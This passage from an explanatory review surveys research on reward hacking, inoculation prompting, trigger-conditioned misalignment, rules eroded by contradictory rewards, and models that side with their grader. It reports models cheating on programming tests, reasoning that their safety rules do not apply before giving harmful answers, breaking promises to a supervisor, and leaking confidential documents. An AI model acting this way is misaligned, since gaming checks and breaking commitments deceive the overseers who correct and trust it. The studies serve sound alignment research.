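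MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the training prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but their cheating no longer spread to the other kinds of misbehaviour. This was the most reliable remedy they tried, whereas later training on human feedback left a model that still misbehaved in some contexts. Cheating could earn the same reward under either prompt, so the rewards alone don't explain why it spread only when the prompt didn't present it as acceptable.

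In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with wrong tests, so correct programs failed and cheating passed. The prompt included hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had discovered cheating cheated almost every time. They also misbehaved more in unrelated tests, such as one in which a trading assistant could frame a colleague to increase its own influence. Models trained with permission to cheat misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, so the effect may not hold for every model.

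### Making the behaviour less surprising

Tan and colleagues think inoculation works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. GPT-4.1 rarely answers an English question in Spanish, so fitting a Spanish answer normally requires a large change to the model. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the change needed is much smaller. The capitals are still surprising, so the model learns them as usual.

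In the simplest case, a single parameter sets the log-odds of answering in Spanish. Each Spanish example raises that parameter in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives to Spanish. If the instruction raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so each example changes the parameter much less. Similarly, in the allergy task, when one food already predicted a reaction, people attributed less of the reaction to the other foods.

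Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express this as "explaining away". In their formula, the log-probability of an answer after ideal training is its original log-probability plus a contribution from each property that the reward favours. An instruction can supply the contribution of an unwanted property in advance:

what training must add = what the reward favours − what the instruction already supplies

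When developers remove the instruction, only what training added remains. If the instruction already made the model show the unwanted property as much as the reward favoured, training has added none of that property.

On this account, an instruction that brings out more of the unwanted behaviour before training should leave less of it afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found this pattern. Tan and colleagues tested the idea differently, first teaching a small model that Bob answers in Spanish and Alice answers in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. Kutasov and colleagues mention the reverse case, in which putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers made training on those answers more effective, presumably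 because good behaviour was then more surprising.

The account needs some adjustment to fit the reward hacking experiments. The models that had permission to cheat still learned to do it, so the instruction had left them something to learn about cheating. It seems to have weakened the connection between cheating and a generally bad character. Tan and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without the instruction, the models still wrote insecure code but were much less malicious in other ways. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to bring out bad behaviour before training, perhaps because the model refuses. The instructions are therefore unlikely to work only by supplying that behaviour in advance, and their meaning probably matters too.

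### When the instruction comes back

An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction to do so. They then asked it unrelated questions with the same instruction in the prompt. About 22% of its answers were harmful or malicious if another model had written the wrong trivia answers used in training, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training a model on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, so inoculation may be safer there.

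Other prompts can have the same effect even if they mean something quite different. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the special format of those 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. But the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced substantial rates. This looks like generalisation based on similarity to the wording of the training prompt. A model that had learned when the instruction applied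 should have treated its opposite differently.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a partial remedy of adding a few examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. The unwanted behaviour then appears less in other contexts, though people can still get it by asking for it.

### Putting the permission into documents

If permission to cheat works in a prompt, a model might also learn it beforehand from documents. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training tasks. A model trained on them gave answers approving of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and rated its own cheating more favourably. When it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models given neither the documents nor the permission. Its four training runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour,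 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models' five runs.

A second set of documents did have the intended effect. It linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often when it answered ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new connection more easily than they can break an old one, and the model had probably learned to connect cheating with bad character from its original training text.

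O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a word so that it would have no existing associations. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents about AIs that misbehaved only when this word put them in a special quarantine mode. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice with the word in its prompt. Without the word, it gave such advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompt but not the documents. Other misbehaviour was also less frequent, at 17% compared with 41%. The benefit was not reliable in a smaller and a larger model, and prompts resembling the training prompt could still bring back the bad behaviour. An ordinary inoculation prompt worked at least as well.

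### Stating a rule and following it

Models can also go in the other direction, from examples to a stated rule. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, but never described it. When asked about themselves, the models could often describe the behaviour, for instance by saying that they liked to take risks. Some models had learned to behave differently when the prompt contained a certain trigger. According to Tan and colleagues, these models tended to agree that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on a feature of the user's message.

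The training examples were not in the prompt when the models answered, so training must have changed their parameters in ways that affected both their behaviour and their descriptions of it. This makes it less likely that the models had learned only separate responses to separate prompts. It does not show that the description guides the behaviour, since one change in the parameters could have produced both.

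Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about a charter that assigns crews without considering price, and others on documents about choosing the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 cases in which both rules led to the same crew. In later cases where the rules led to different crews, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the other documents.

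Then the researchers replaced 164 of the cases, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model with the charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time, but it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. A model that learned from rewards and reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Asking a model which rule it follows is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on cases where the rules lead to different choices.

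### Reading as part of a learner's history

A behaviourist could point out that training on documents is part of a model's history. The two cheese models had different histories, so their different behaviour is no surprise. In the earlier notation, *b* = f(*h*, *s*) still holds as long as *h* includes everything the model has trained on.

But the documents fit less easily into a history of reinforcement. Nobody rewarded the models for preferring cheap art or for acting on what they had read. One could call it reinforcement when training on text makes each next word more probable, but reinforcing the sentences about cheese in the pro-America documents doesn't by itself explain why the model's opinions on economic policy changed. Using the word so broadly would also invite Chomsky's complaint.

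A better reply is that the documents contained examples as well as rules. The pro-America collection includes product reviews supposedly written by the assistant and a transcript of it discussing cheese. Baines and colleagues tested how much such examples matter. Their charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning cases demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% of the time without them. For a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. When the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of these two clauses with the same amount of description, the benefit shrank in both models. The additional examples therefore caused some, but not all, of the apparent effect of stating a rule.

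The documents were also absent from the prompt during the tests, so they were not acting as discriminative stimuli. They fit better with the proposal that rules alter the effects of other stimuli, although here the documents altered the effects of later training. The interaction that Baines and colleagues calculated measures this effect directly, and it appeared in only about half of their tests.

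Knowing how much of each kind of training a model has had is not enough to predict such effects. The 164 conflicting cases had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. A short instruction prevented cheating from spreading, while 200 million tokens of documents with much the same message made it spread more. These results depend partly on the content of the training and partly on what the model already associates with that content. A history account can include those associations as the product of earlier training, but it must also include how the model combines the old training with the new. This is part of the function *g*, which turns a learner's history into a mechanism and is not contained in a list of the model's training data.

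## Rewards that contradict a learned rule

Rewards, like examples, can contradict a stated rule. Developers often teach a model rules of behaviour and then train it further by reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward may favour breaking those rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) set up this conflict deliberately in *It's Just a Small Weapon*.

The researchers taught five rules to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, using documents, example answers and rewards for following the rules. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, and favour America. The original model already followed the first three to some extent but had neither of the two preferences, so it was easy to tell from these whether the training had worked. After training, the models nearly always picked the listed cheese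 and the American company.

The rules came in three versions. The bare version gave no reasons. The assigned version instructed the model to follow the rules because its constitution required it. The value-grounded version derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. One of its arguments was that nobody would adopt American AI that helped people hurt each other.

### Rewards for harmful answers

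The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests carried a certain mark. Harmful answers to the same requests without the mark lost reward. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to 313 marked requests that they had not trained on.

| Earlier training | Before these rewards | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
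| No rules | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Five rules | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Five rules, with rule-following still rewarded on other requests | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |
| Four rules, without the one about harm | Under 1% | 59% | Not tested |

The rules slowed the models down at first, but the gap had almost closed by 120 steps. Continuing to reward rule-following elsewhere slowed them further but did not stop them. More reinforcement learning alone did not explain the harmful answers. When Khursheed and colleagues replaced the marked harmful requests with harmless ones, the rate of harmful answers rose only to about the original model's starting level.

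In the last row, a model that had never learned the rule about harm was slowed about as much as the models that had, so the rule can't explain the delay.

A simpler explanation may be that the models with rules started with fewer harmful answers for the rewards to strengthen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning with an equation borrowed from population genetics. If a fraction π of the model's answers show the behaviour, and those answers earn Ā more than average on a standardised scale, then in each batch

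change in log π ≈ κη Ā,

where κη is a constant for the training method. The report fitted this constant to one run and used it to predict changes in reward across 318 runs. How common a behaviour becomes depends on how common it was to begin with as well as on how well it pays.

Khursheed and colleagues' models produced 16 answers to each request at every step. If 8% of answers are harmful, about a quarter of these sets will contain no harmful answer. If 1% are harmful, about 85% of the sets will contain none, and rewards can't strengthen harmful answers in a set without any. These figures assume that every request is equally likely to get a harmful answer, which is surely too simple. The model without the rule about harm also started with under 1% harmful answers, so the lack of harmful answers to reward would explain why it was just as slow.

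The models mostly learned to respect the mark and still refused nearly all unmarked requests. In a separate run with a different, arbitrary mark, the original model ended up answering 96% of marked requests harmfully and fewer than 1% of unmarked ones, but partway through it had answered up to a third of the unmarked requests. It also answered some requests with similar marks, so what it learned was partly based on similarity.

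### Arguing that the rule does not apply

Adults in the button-pressing experiments often kept following a false instruction, but stopped when following it cost them money. These models lost reward when they refused marked requests, so it is not very surprising that they stopped refusing them. Their outputs still mentioned their rules, which is more surprising.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Khursheed and colleagues used another model to classify it. By 120 steps, 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers came after an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. One rule-trained model, for instance, accepted that a request involved a crime but reasoned that the crime was not violent. The original model often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

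The rule-trained models could still identify harmful requests. In about 86% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it, compared with 24% of the original model's harmful answers. Restating the rules in the prompt reduced harmful answers in all 12 models tested, but most of the effect of the rewards remained.

The rewards depended only on the final answers, so the models were not directly rewarded for finding reasons to set the rules aside. But a model that checks its rules before answering can earn the reward only if it concludes that it should answer. Updates that strengthen a rewarded answer also strengthen the reasoning that led to it. The rewards may therefore have changed the conclusion the models usually reached without stopping them from consulting the rules.

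This makes it hard to say whether the models still had the rule. They could state it and recognise cases it might cover, but it no longer controlled their answers to marked requests. The trading dispatcher similarly quoted its charter and then chose the cheapest crew, though it did not have to argue that the charter was irrelevant.

### Cheating on code

The other contradictory rewards were for gaming evaluations. The researchers trained the models for 50 steps on programming tasks in which cheating could earn the reward. They then gave the models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so no program that followed the instructions could pass.

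On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with assigned rules averaged 52%, and those with value-grounded rules averaged 13%. Khursheed and colleagues found that this difference was no larger than the variation between runs, and each average came from only two or three runs. Ordinary bug-fixing training, where the models could not pass by editing the tests, left the rates at 0.5% and 6.4%.

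The researchers also tried rewarding rule-following during this training. About a quarter of the text the models produced at each step answered questions about the rules, including some about not gaming a measure of success. This did not reduce cheating on the programming tasks. The questions were single exchanges, while the programming tasks took many steps and involved tools, so the models may have learned to follow the rule in one setting and break it in the other.

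On another set of programming tasks, monitoring models caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' cheating than of the original model's. The difference disappeared when Khursheed and colleagues compared only the 70 tasks on which every model had cheated. It apparently arose because the rule-trained models cheated on different tasks, not because they had become better at hiding it.

### What the rewards left alone

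The rules kept some influence on tasks unlike the rewarded ones. One test used short writing tasks with an obvious way to game the score, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". After all the models had been rewarded for cheating on code, the rule-trained models gamed these scores about half as often as the original model. Rewards for harmful answers made the original model lie more on an honesty test but hardly affected the rule-trained models.

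This is weaker evidence of resistance than it may seem, because the rewards were for programming or for marked requests and may have had little effect on how the models wrote thank-you notes. But the effects did spread in some directions. After being rewarded for harmful answers, every model was more likely to do harm when acting as an agent, for example by sending confidential documents to an outsider.

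Rules can also weaken when nothing contradicts them. The preference for America often weakened during later training, regardless of what was rewarded, while the cheese preference mostly lasted. In the control runs with harmless requests, the models still picked the listed cheese at least 90% of the time, but picked the American company from 19% to 89% of the time. A decline in rule-following after contradictory rewards is therefore not always caused by the contradiction.

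### Did the reasons matter?

The reasons in the rules changed how the models explained their choices. When asked why it had chosen an American company, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, while the model with value-grounded rules talked about American jobs and industry. But the reasons had little effect on what the models did once rewards favoured breaking the rules. After 60 steps of rewards for harmful answers, the three models averaged between 55% and 64%, and they argued about equally often that the rule against harm did not apply.

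In the one exception, the researchers rewarded rule-following only on unmarked requests, and the assigned version reached 25–31%, compared with 53–65% for the value-grounded version and 45–58% for the bare one. The advantage did not appear in the other arrangements they tried.

Li and colleagues had found that explaining rules made models less likely to reinterpret them. The two results don't directly conflict, because Li and colleagues' models were not later rewarded for breaking the rules. The quality of the reasons may also matter. Loyalty to one country is a roundabout reason not to help someone commit a crime, and a model could easily learn to recite it without relying on it. Khursheed and colleagues also taught each version of the rules only once, to one fairly small model, so they could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

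### The same number of rewards

Contradictory rewards change what a model does, and rewards can also change how quickly it later learns something else, even if its current answers don't show this. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) tested this with a design from animal research. In a 1967 experiment, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. A day later, most of the dogs that had lacked control failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier.

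Schulz used 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model that had learned to answer "B, then A" in a button game. Both copies in a pair then trained on the same answers in the same order. Each of the 64 updates used eight answers, two of which were "B, then A", and gave two rewards. One copy was rewarded for the "B, then A" answers. The other was rewarded for two answers chosen at random, so it received the same number of rewards, but they did not depend on what the answers were.

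Both copies next learned a new game with three answers in a row, three options and different symbols. They learned it from correct examples instead of rewards. Not counting a slight lead at the start, the copies whose rewards had followed their answers gained 8.67 percentage points more than their partners over the first eight updates, and they were ahead in all 16 pairs.

An earlier experiment by Schulz, in which the copies chose their own answers, helps explain the difference. Copies that received no rewards served as a baseline. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the baseline, while those without control did about as well as the baseline. The dogs showed the opposite pattern, since those without control did worse than dogs that had never been shocked. However, copies that trained on the controlling copies' answers without the rewards gained 3.35 points more than the baseline.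 Much of the benefit could therefore have come from practising a consistent answer, which is why the later experiment kept the answers the same.

The copies' answers before the new task did not predict which would learn faster, so two models that behave alike could respond differently to the same correction. For two of the four target answers in the earlier experiment, the copies with control started behind their partners and overtook them within four updates. Schulz could predict the advantage from the copies' parameters, and traced it to how far each training step moved their answers, not to where they started.

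An adequate description of a model's history must therefore include what its rewards depended on, not just how many there were. But the contingency may have mattered only because rewards for the same answer every time push the parameters in a consistent direction, while rewards for random answers push them in directions that partly cancel out. Schulz leaves open whether any consistent push would have the same effect. The models were small, the games were artificial, and the rewarded answer was one the models already gave, so the result provides little evidence yet about the effect of rewards that contradict a rule.

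### Does the model aim at the reward?

Khursheed and colleagues' models may have broken their rules without wanting the reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training a model with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that sets the size and direction of an update, and the model need not receive that number or any information about it. Reward strengthens whatever in the model produced the answer, which might be a habit, a skill or an aim unrelated to reward.

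Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would have to prefer the reward with no pizza to the pizza with no reward. The CoinRun agents don't fit this description, because they ran past the coin that had always earned their reward. In a later note, Turner limited the argument to training methods that adjust the model directly according to the rewards its actions earn.

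The argument shows that a model need not come to aim at reward, but doesn't rule it out. A language model's training data includes text about training, graders and test scores. If the model reasons about what the grader will reward, and its answer then earns a reward, the update strengthens that reasoning along with everything else that produced the answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens often enough to matter.

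### Siding with the grader

A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the intentions and rewards agree. To tell these models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents claiming the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any model had behaved, so the copies had no examples to imitate.

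The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the job later turned out to require that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
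| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise almost as often before it had read any documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9%. This fall occurred when it believed that the grader valued honesty, even though it also believed that the company's leaders preferred it to finish the task.

The same trend appeared with trivial programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, four successive versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or over European law. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties. This makes it unlikely that later versions had just become better at learning from documents, since that should have increased the differences in every comparison.

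The method also detected a difference in models that other researchers had trained to cheat. On one choice of style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the ways of cheating that these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned something broader than particular tricks. For some of them, "doing what the grader wants" may have become a response class. Similarly, the children whom an adult had rewarded for obedience went on to copy that adult's unrewarded movements.

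The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model. vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). That was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. Still, reinforcement learning may not produce this tendency in every model.

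This evidence suggests that a history of reward can leave a model with something like an aim of pleasing its grader, though it doesn't refute Turner's account of how reward works. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that seeks the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

More varied training helped pigeons judge new pictures and helped language models follow a changed card rule, and it may also help reward-seeking spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

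A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a habit suited to one kind of task grows by about 1% with each update on that kind of task, while the general strategy "do what the grader wants" grows by the same amount with every update on any task. The general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than each habit. Training lasts for 1,000 updates, divided equally among the kinds of task.

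| Kinds of task | Growth of each habit | Growth of general strategy | General strategy relative to each habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22,000-fold | 22,000-fold | 0.001 |
| 2 | 150-fold | 22,000-fold | 0.15 |
| 4 | 12-fold | 22,000-fold | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 22,000-fold | 8.1 |

The general strategy never catches up with the habits when there is only one kind of task, but it overtakes them when there are four, even though it earns no more than they do on any single task. Real training is much messier, because habits also carry over between tasks and growth slows once most answers earn the reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier 2026 essay, reached a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which reward-seeking came to dominate if the tasks were varied enough, no matter how rare it was at the start.

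But as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, doing what they intend would also work across many tasks, so a variety of tasks alone doesn't favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict, because a model that follows the developers' intentions then loses reward.

The researchers could largely correct the CoinRun agents by moving the coin in a few training levels. Developers cannot correct reward-seeking in a similar way by changing the rewards. If they fix a faulty grader, a model that correctly predicts the new grader's judgements will still earn the reward.
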